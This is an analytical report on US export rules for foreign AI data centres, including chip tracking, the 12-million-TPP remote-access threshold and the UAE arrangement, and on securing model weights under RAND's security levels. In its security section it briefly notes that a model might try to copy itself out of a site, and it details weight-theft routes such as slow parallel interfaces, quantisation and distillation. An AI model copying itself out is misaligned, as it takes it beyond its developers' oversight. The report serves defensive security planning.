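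Staff who entered the data centre without an escort had to pass checks. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a Chinese company. This could have slowed recruitment in the Middle East or South-East Asia, where Chinese technology companies employ many engineers.

Operators had to track chips from the factory to disposal and report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days. Twice a year they also had to account for every advanced chip at each facility, including those that had failed, moved or been resold. If 10,000 chips arrived at a site, 200 failed and 9,000 were running, the operator would have to explain the other 800. A dishonest operator could still report 9,800 running chips, and only a visit would show that the report was false.

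### Limits on training

Approved companies needed permission from BIS to use data centres outside the listed places to train the most advanced closed models. They also needed permission to rent out chips anywhere to a company headquartered outside those places for such training. These rules applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developer did not publish the weights, unless the model was less powerful than the best model with published weights. Separate conditions restricted where companies could store the weights.

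The Malaysian site was large enough for this limit to matter. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If it averages 40% of that during training, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days. A site with 100,000 chips would take about a month.

The site could have fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) under a more generous limit of 25% of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that is about 72 days of work for all 10,000 chips. The site could not have trained a new model as advanced as the leading ones, but companies could run even those for customers without restriction, unless the United States introduced equivalent limits at home.

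The supplement also made companies responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for unlawful surveillance, censorship or other human rights abuses. It did not say how a company renting out machines should detect such uses.

If a company broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its approval in one country or worldwide, refuse it further chips and impose other penalties under US law. Revocation would not bring back chips already installed, so it would have worried a company that needed the next generation of chips much more than one that already had all it wanted.

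### The argument over the scheme

BIS's main argument for the 2024 programme was speed. Trusted companies would go through one demanding review and could then plan data centres knowing that the chips would arrive. This would have helped a company expanding every few months, but one that wanted to equip a single data centre once might have found an ordinary licence easier because the programme's application required so much. It is unknown how long a review would have taken.

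Supporters could also present security as a condition of access. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an operator that would not pay for guards and vetting could not get approval. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes the rule's aim as giving advanced chips and models to companies and countries willing to accept security measures. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, but several prominent US technology firms opposed it.

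American chip makers objected mainly to the rule's breadth. Their trade association, SIA (2025), called it "poorly calibrated" and complained that its worldwide licensing and country quotas covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. This objection applies more to the quotas than to vetting data centres. The 2024 programme had no quotas and added no new licence requirements.

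Many friendly governments disliked their place in the ranking. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that the top group left out Iceland, Israel and 17 of the EU's 27 members. A German company could have built data centres in Poland under a universal approval, while a Polish company would have needed a national approval and an arrangement between the Polish and US governments to build in its own country. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, reports that when the Trump administration dropped the rule, it said that giving partners "second-tier" status was harmful. It also argued that the rule burdened industry and "stifled American innovation".

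Critics also feared that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, asserts that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with other suppliers, but does not name any. The risk was plausible, because a country that had used up its allocation would have had little reason not to buy from Huawei, but it also depended on whether Chinese companies could make enough good chips to export. The Trump administration took the competition seriously. When BIS dropped the rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

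Most of these objections concern the quotas and the ranking of countries. BIS could have dropped both and kept the vetting, inspections and customer reports, as it had used them in 2024 without quotas or a ranking. The complexity is harder to remove, because a review of owners, suppliers, staff, buildings and customers will be complicated however few countries it applies to.

### Did BIS approve anyone?

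BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime. It stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it on 19 November 2026. In that document, BIS confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

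There is no public sign that BIS approved a data centre under either version. BIS had promised to publish the name and location of each approved site in the regulations, so an approval should have been easy to see. Companies had only about three months to apply before the January 2025 rule changed the conditions, and another four before BIS abandoned that rule. BIS had not promised to publish pending applications, so one could have been under review when the programme ended without the public knowing.

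The 2024 programme almost certainly ended when BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS restored some older licence requirements at the same time, but apparently not the 2024 version of this programme. Holland & Knight list the Data Center VEU authorisation among the provisions that BIS removed, and Katten also include the programme in the rescission. Gayed adds that BIS deleted it from section 748.15, the part of the regulations that had contained the 2024 version. Morrison Foerster name two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept, neither of which provides a way to approve a data centre: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with US technology.

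## What do US export rules now require of foreign data centres?

US export rules for foreign data centres now depend mainly on who uses the computers and where the data centre is. Under the interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another restricted country. The supplier also needs a licence for most shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. The rule took effect before BIS considered public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027.

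### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that US export rules did not cover renting computing power. BIS reasoned that no licence was needed because the provider sent its customer no goods, software or technology.

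In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became some of the largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres built there to serve customers in China.

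BIS now says that the 2023 wording always covered some of these rentals. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies that wording where a restricted company is a data centre's only remote user or uses more than 50% of its computing power. The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, depends on an amount of computing power rather than a share.

The two tests can give different results. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100 chips at a small site, it has 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. But it uses 60% of the site's capacity, so BIS would expect the supplier to have a licence under the 2023 rule. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at the Malaysian site, it uses only 10% of the capacity, but it has 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

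### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The new control applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is equivalent to at least 758 H100s. WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice that amount without a licence.

The threshold is below the number of chips needed to train a leading model from scratch in a practical time. At the speed assumed earlier, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted training abroad. But BIS also wants to limit who can run advanced models, because it fears they could support cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation. A few hundred chips are enough to run a trained model for many users.

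TPP measures computing capacity, regardless of how long it is used. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s for ten years without triggering the new control, but renting 1,000 for a week would trigger it.

The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Iraq, Lebanon and Cambodia. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

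Lawyers describe what counts towards the threshold in slightly different ways. WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted "companies" receive at a site, and National Law Review to access for "a company". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s, they would exceed the threshold together but not separately, so a cautious operator would combine their totals.

BIS also counts computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and says a digital link is enough. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. The supplier needs a licence if the two sites share work, because the company then has 12.7 million TPP rather than 6.3 million at each separate site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites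 consider keeping the machines that serve restricted customers apart from the rest.

A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one large model on all 7,000 chips would require linking the sites, which could bring the sites within the definition. The company could still run a separate copy of a finished model at each site.

Indirect use includes providing models to a restricted company as well as training them for it. A Singaporean firm that used 1,000 rented chips to supply a Chinese bank with an AI model could therefore fall under the rule, even if the bank never logged in to the data centre.

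### What the supplier has to find out

A supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement by not asking questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule also requires suppliers to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and to be able to produce it. This information must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers.

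For the Malaysian site, the chip supplier would ask the operator for its checks on both tenants (the ministry and the AI developer). It would also ask who owned the developer and whether it trained or supplied models for Chinese companies. If the developer rented some of its chips to others, the supplier would need to know about those customers too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to this information about their customers' customers.

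BIS still presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use when the operator withholds the information because it promised its customers confidentiality. Malaysian operators that made such promises may have to renegotiate their contracts to keep buying chips.

A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that serving restricted companies above the threshold will require one. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence. The control applies to any machine that contains the chips, and makers of foreign servers cannot use the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American parts.

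### When the customers change

The rule binds data centre operators as well as suppliers. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, although the chips don't move. If the AI developer left the Malaysian site and a Chinese company wanted to rent 2,000 of the chips there, the operator would need a licence from BIS before agreeing. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with an American company. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by US companies are not exempt.

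Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so operators cannot assume they can keep their Chinese customers.

It is unclear what such a licence would permit. An operator that received its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer since then is neither importing anything nor changing how it uses the chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified the prohibition these operators would break without a licence, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. In practice, BIS's main leverage over these operators is probably their need for newer chips.

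### The exception for recommender systems

Under the new control, a Chinese online shop or video app can rent more than 12 million TPP without a licence if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems incorporating generative models do not qualify.

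This distinction is reasonable in principle, because a program that ranks videos is of little use for designing weapons, but it is difficult to check at a data centre. The same H100s can rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not see what software its customers run.

### Five countries with a licence for every use

Suppliers need a licence for data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the data centre's customers do. BIS chose these countries because it considers chips there more likely than normal to be diverted to forbidden users. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

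The exemption for recipients with US headquarters or a US parent covers only the licence to receive chips, and it depends on detailed monthly reports from the supplier. An American cloud company in Johor could receive 10,000 chips without a licence, but would need one to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The exemption for recommender systems covers renting out chips but not importing them, so a Malaysian operator would still need a licence to import the chips.

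The table shows how the two new requirements combine. In each case the site has 10,000 H100s.

| Site | Restricted customers | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | None | Yes | No |
| American operator in Malaysia | None | No, but the supplier reports monthly | No |
| American operator in Malaysia | Chinese company with 1,000 chips | No, but the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
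| Japanese operator in Japan | Chinese company with 1,000 chips | No | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Japan | Chinese company with 500 chips | No | No |

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has its own arrangement, which most law firms' summaries of the November rule leave out. Holland & Knight report that chips for the UAE need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. These entities are almost certainly those BIS listed in July 2026, when it relaxed other export controls on the country.

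Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes three groups on the July list. The first is UAE government agencies, which can receive advanced chips without a licence, but that approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. The second group, local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies, is also approved. The third is two Emirati AI companies, which Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, names as G42 and Core42. The buyer and every end user of the chips must be on the list.

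The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027, four months from now, unless they "become US companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. BIS has not defined the phrase, which could mean moving their headquarters, selling a majority of their shares or something else.

The list grew out of an AI agreement that the two governments signed in May 2025. The agreement includes a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. One gigawatt could supply about 830,000 H100s at the power use per chip assumed earlier, including cooling. In return, the UAE promised to protect American technology from diversion and, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

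Security remains part of this arrangement. Morgan Lewis reports that earlier authorisations came with American demands on physical security, cyber security and diversion, and that some Emirati companies developed special compliance programmes to meet them. The firm expects these programmes to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. However, a newcomer cannot prepare for individually negotiated terms as easily as it could for the VEU conditions, which BIS published in the regulations.

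BIS warned that a place on the July list does not override the controls on end uses and end users in part 744 of its regulations, which include section 744.24. Like any other operator, G42 would therefore need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

### Selling chips to China and promoting exports

The United States is also willing to license some chips for China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, introduced case-by-case review for certain advanced chips, subject to conditions. A seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of its shipments of that chip to American customers. The buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

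A Chinese company may therefore be able to either apply to import chips or rent them from an operator abroad that applies for a licence. The January policy limits the total quantity and protects supplies for American buyers, while the November rule has no overall cap and BIS has to weigh each request separately.

The government also wants other countries to use American AI. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which supports "full-stack" packages that combine the parts of an AI system, from hardware to software. Companies in the programme must still comply with export controls. An Indonesian buyer could therefore receive American help to obtain a package and still have to wait for BIS to license the chips in it.

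The two policies are compatible if BIS decides licence applications quickly. Slow decisions could drive the same buyers to Chinese suppliers, which was one of the objections to the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Early reactions

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of controls on advanced computing under the current Trump administration. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

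The most serious legal objection is that BIS may lack the power to control a service. Congress considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have let BIS restrict remote access to chips through cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS supported it, which suggests that BIS thought it needed the legislation. BIS can answer that section 744.24 regulates the hardware, and that export licences have always depended partly on what the buyer will do with the goods. This answer is convincing when a supplier is about to ship chips to a site it knows will serve a Chinese company, but weaker when a foreign operator that already has the chips changes tenants.

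Lawyers have also criticised BIS's claim that some past deployments broke a 2023 rule. National Law Review mocks the idea that rentals many companies thought were legal had been violations since then, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements "contestable". BIS's claim is narrower than National Law Review suggests, because it covers only restricted companies that used most of a site or bought the chips. Even so, BIS has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves, so an operator whose main customer was Chinese has to decide whether to report conduct it may not consider a violation.

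Nvidia had set a looser limit just before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that in early November Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Under that limit, the 10,000-chip site could have used up to 4,900 chips for Chinese customers, more than six times the new threshold. Tom's Hardware questions how effective Nvidia's limit was.

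Enforcement will depend heavily on the data centre operator and the chip supplier. Neither gains by discovering that a customer has a Chinese parent, because the operator earns money from its tenants and the supplier from selling chips. The presumption of knowledge gives both a reason to ask about ownership, but it applies only if the operator refuses to answer or leaves obvious gaps. A tenant that hides its owner behind several companies might satisfy an honest operator and supplier.

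How strictly BIS will act also depends on politics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between making deals with China and robustly enforcing the controls on chips and computing power, but considers a middle path more likely. BIS decides licences case by case, which gives it wide discretion to be strict or lenient.

### Customers instead of locks

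A review under the VEU programme would have covered an operator's guards, staff, networks and suppliers, as well as its customers, before the chips arrived. Under section 744.24, the need for a licence depends on the customers, regardless of the site's security. A site that met the strictest federal security standards would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, while a poorly guarded site in Japan with no restricted customers would not need one.

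Checking customers is cheaper for most operators, and it addresses the way Chinese companies were getting computing power. A Chinese tenant could log in to a Malaysian data centre remotely, however well the site was guarded. But customer checks don't stop someone from stealing the chips or breaking into the network. BIS could still ask about security when it reviews a licence for Malaysia or Brazil, but an American company building in either country is exempt from that review, even if its security is weak.

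The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. Moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so an operator in Virginia could apparently rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under section 744.24, while an operator in Japan could not.

When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models and the conditions on where approved companies could store them. BIS had never enforced either. A developer that keeps such weights at a foreign data centre now largely decides for itself how well to protect them.

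## What security would a site that trains advanced AI need?

A site that trains advanced AI mainly has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them gets the result of the whole training run, and the thief may be a foreign state. Ordinary security certificates cover part of the defence, but their requirements are not designed around an attacker of that kind.

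The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole a trained model would avoid that cost and pay only to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the stolen copy. The developer also needs backups in another building in case of a fire like the one in Strasbourg, and has to guard each backup as well as the original.

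### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Existing rules it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs | General good practice |
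| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests | NIST's guidance on secure software |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Machines used only for the weights, no direct reading of them, two independent layers of defence | NIST's rules for contractors with sensitive unclassified data |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers, about 100 security staff | FedRAMP High |
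| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks or tamper-proof devices, armed guards, eight layers | Protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

A layer is independent if it should still hold when all the others have failed.

RAND did not intend the levels as a standard for certification. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

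Since then, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consults security staff from AI companies. Their March draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less from isolation.

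Under the draft, the weights would sit in an enclave with no connection to outside networks and a hardware limit on how much data could leave. Only tested and signed programs could run there, so researchers could not try out new code directly on the weights. The AI could run its own experiments on machines outside the enclave. Staff would work in windowless, shielded rooms, always at least two at a time.

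RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models and says companies can build them today with proven technologies. Training is harder to secure because researchers keep changing the programs that handle the weights.

Little is public about which level the leading companies have reached. Thiergart gave her own estimate in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, but said first that the answer was not publicly stated anywhere. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Any company where this happened fell short of SL2. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but their involvement does not show what attacks their own sites could withstand.

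### What ordinary certificates miss

RAND adds about 40 items at SL4, and controls equivalent to FedRAMP High (now called Class D) are only one of them. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is weaker evidence of security, because a company can earn one by planning for attacks by criminals instead of spies.

Some familiar controls also work less well at an AI site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools designed for ordinary business networks may not handle the volume of data. If 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, shutting them down for two days to investigate an alarm costs almost $1 million, so managers will be tempted to keep them running.

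Hardware is a weak point because someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass the software defences. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that intense demand has left AI hardware with a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. This should reveal a fault that affects every chip, but it could easily miss a few altered ones. If ten chips in 10,000 were altered and the buyer tested 200, it would miss all ten about 82% of the time.

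Insiders are harder to guard against, since some people need access to do their jobs. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own programs on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Companies can check references and criminal records, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough to protect against a state and leave open whether governments must help.

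Guo and Tomlinson also classify AI agents as insiders, because the agents act autonomously inside the site. The SL5 draft notes that a model might try to copy itself out, but does not yet include measures specifically against this.

Attackers can also use side channels, which are unintended signals such as a computer's radio emissions, power use or timing. The SL5 draft requires shielding and special power supplies to block them. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that data centre standards rarely require enough of this protection except at classified sites. At a shared site, the next tenant may also be able to read data left in a chip's memory if nobody clears it between jobs. At the Malaysian site with 10,000 chips, the AI developer would need at least a room separate from the ministry's to reach SL4.

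A large model is spread over many chips, which exchange data constantly during training. Encrypting the site's internet connection does not protect the data travelling between chips inside the site. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to encrypt this traffic, and to protect their memory even if an attacker controls the server around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not design such protection to withstand physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so a data centre operator cannot quickly add them when an assessor finds them missing.

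Links between sites create a conflict between security and scale. Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires staff to carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives instead. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make training across several sites impossible and are asking for better ideas.

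### A limit on how fast weights can leave

Model weights are large, so a slow connection can delay a thief who has already broken in. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes. BIS included a version of this safeguard in Supplement No. 10, the security conditions of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

The operator had to work out how fast each interface to the weights needed to send out data for its legitimate purpose, then monitor the flow and block anything faster. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator also had to limit the interface to a narrow, well-defined function, such as answering questions or fine-tuning the model, and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

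For a model of one terabyte, the boundary is:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 63,400 bytes, or about 63 kilobytes, a second

The table applies the rule to three interfaces, assuming four bytes of text per token (the unit in which a model produces text).

| Interface to a one-terabyte model | Maximum output per second | Time to send out one terabyte | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers run any program over a fast network | 125 megabytes | 2.2 hours | No |
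| Chatbot produces 20,000 tokens a second for all users | 80 kilobytes | 145 days | Yes, if narrow and secured |
| Researchers run any program over a slow connection | 60 kilobytes | 193 days | Yes, if the work needs that rate |

The rule would therefore have allowed a busy chatbot, which sends out text, not weights. It targeted the first kind of access, which is broad enough for a hacker or employee to copy the whole model in an afternoon. Stealing the model over the slow connection would take more than six months, so monitoring might catch the theft in time.

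But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only 250 gigabytes, which would take 48 days at 60 kilobytes a second. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities, and at 4 bits each, those would take 12 days. It recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which would lower the boundary to about 6 kilobytes a second.

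The six-month test also applied to each interface separately, so four slow connections, each just below the boundary, could together send out the full terabyte in 48 days. RAND's limits apply to total output. At SL3, it suggests a limit of 1% of the size of the weights per year for researchers running their own programs. At SL4, all network connections together may send out about 5% per year. For a one-terabyte model, these limits come to about 317 and 1,585 bytes a second. The BIS boundary for a single interface was 200 times the first limit and 40 times the second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether stricter limits would work and how much they would obstruct legitimate research.

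Limiting interfaces does not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the site, or prevent distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate it. BIS required operators to secure their interfaces against extraction, but Guo and Tomlinson recommend a different kind of defence, which is to monitor and analyse users' queries to detect distillation. Research methods contain even less information to steal, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

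### Government standards in 2026

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys. According to OSIbeyond's summary for contractors, *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, the framework covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and it protects weights, source code and training data. The Pentagon must address insiders, supply chains, tampering, theft and attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. It must also address continuous monitoring. The summary does not mention side channels or the links between chips.

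The Section 1513 framework is to extend existing schemes such as CMMC, under which the Pentagon checks its contractors' cyber security. Its requirements should increase with the sensitivity of the AI system. Congress expected a plan with timelines and resource needs in June 2026, but the plan would not bind contractors even if the Pentagon delivered it on time. Section 1513 also would not apply to a company that trained a powerful model without doing any defence work.

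The Pentagon already had guidance on securing AI, but DoD (2025) describes it as best practice and lets each part of the department decide how to apply it. Every AI system still needs the usual assessment and authorisation.

NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson in July 2026, in response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft says that established standards are lacking. It analyses threats and suggests defences, such as stricter access control, but does not set requirements that an assessor could check. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, staff and supply chain to related work. The comment period closed on 25 September.

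More detailed standards may follow. A workshop in July included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centre security (NIST, 2026). In May, NIST published *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to supercomputers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends a similar overlay for AI data centres until they have their own standard. An overlay would let FedRAMP's assessors build on controls they already know, but they would need new skills to test chips or shielding.

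In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects NIST's voluntary guidance to end up in government contracts, as NIST's earlier publications did.

### Is the highest level worth the cost?

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach SL5 because AI is becoming part of the American economy, defence and critical infrastructure. Nevo adds that AI will make weaker attackers more dangerous. Wiley, which advises businesses that would have to pay for the security measures, is more cautious. It does not oppose security standards, but it urges companies to press NIST for flexibility and for measures that are practical at scale.

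Whether SL5 is worth its cost depends heavily on how well it would work. Suppose it adds $300 million to the cost of a model and cuts the chance that a state steals the weights from 40% to 10%. It would then be worth buying if a theft would do more than $1 billion of damage. If the chance fell only to 35%, because the best state hackers usually got in anyway, the damage would have to exceed $6 billion.

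A developer would probably count only part of that damage. It would still have its model and could keep selling it, while a stolen copy might help a foreign state attack other people's computers. Governments therefore have a good reason to require the protection or help pay for it.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle to SL5 than money. If one company adopted SL5 and this slowed its researchers, a less careful rival could overtake it, and a state could steal the rival's model instead. A common requirement would reduce this problem, at least among companies in the same country.

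Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies prepare early and accept most of the inconvenience later. They would start now on shielded buildings and secure chips, which take years, so that they could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. This seems a sensible way to limit the inconvenience, but the timing is tight. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. A company that waited until it had such a system before deciding to switch on SL5 would leave the weights exposed for up to six months, and a thief with fast access could copy them in hours.

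## Could approving data centres give a government oversight of AI training?

A government that approves data centres could learn who has enough chips to train an advanced AI model. It would learn much less about what the chips are doing, and almost nothing about what the finished model can do. Some researchers still think data centres are a good place to start, because the most advanced training needs huge, expensive sites that are hard to hide, and chips that only a few companies can make. They call this approach compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling, or collecting information about, the computing power it needs.

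Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a detailed case for it. The argument has four premises:

1. Training an advanced model takes a very large number of advanced chips.
2. A government can find and count chips in such numbers.
3. It can make whoever runs the chips report what they are doing, or refuse certain customers and jobs.
4. The developers that matter most depend on chips the government can reach in this way.

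Belfield accepts that rules based on a model's abilities would be more direct. But developers often discover those abilities only after training, when someone could already steal or misuse the model.

### How many chips does training take?

At the speed assumed earlier (40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for each H100), 100,000 chips would need this long for 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

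The table repeats the calculation for smaller sites, assuming each chip and its cooling use 1.2 kilowatts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Site | Power | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s | 0.9 MW | About a year | More than 10 years |
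| 10,000 H100s | 12 MW | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 120 MW | 3 days | 29 days |

Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The 10,000-chip site could do that in two months, while 750 chips would need more than two years. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) still described the most advanced training as needing many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The chip figures above support their description for a leading model trained from scratch, but not for one that someone fine-tunes or copies from a developer's weights.

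### Can a government find the chips?

A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, because the grid operator has to supply it with about 120 megawatts. Chip supply is also concentrated. According to Belfield, many steps in making chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods that governments control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

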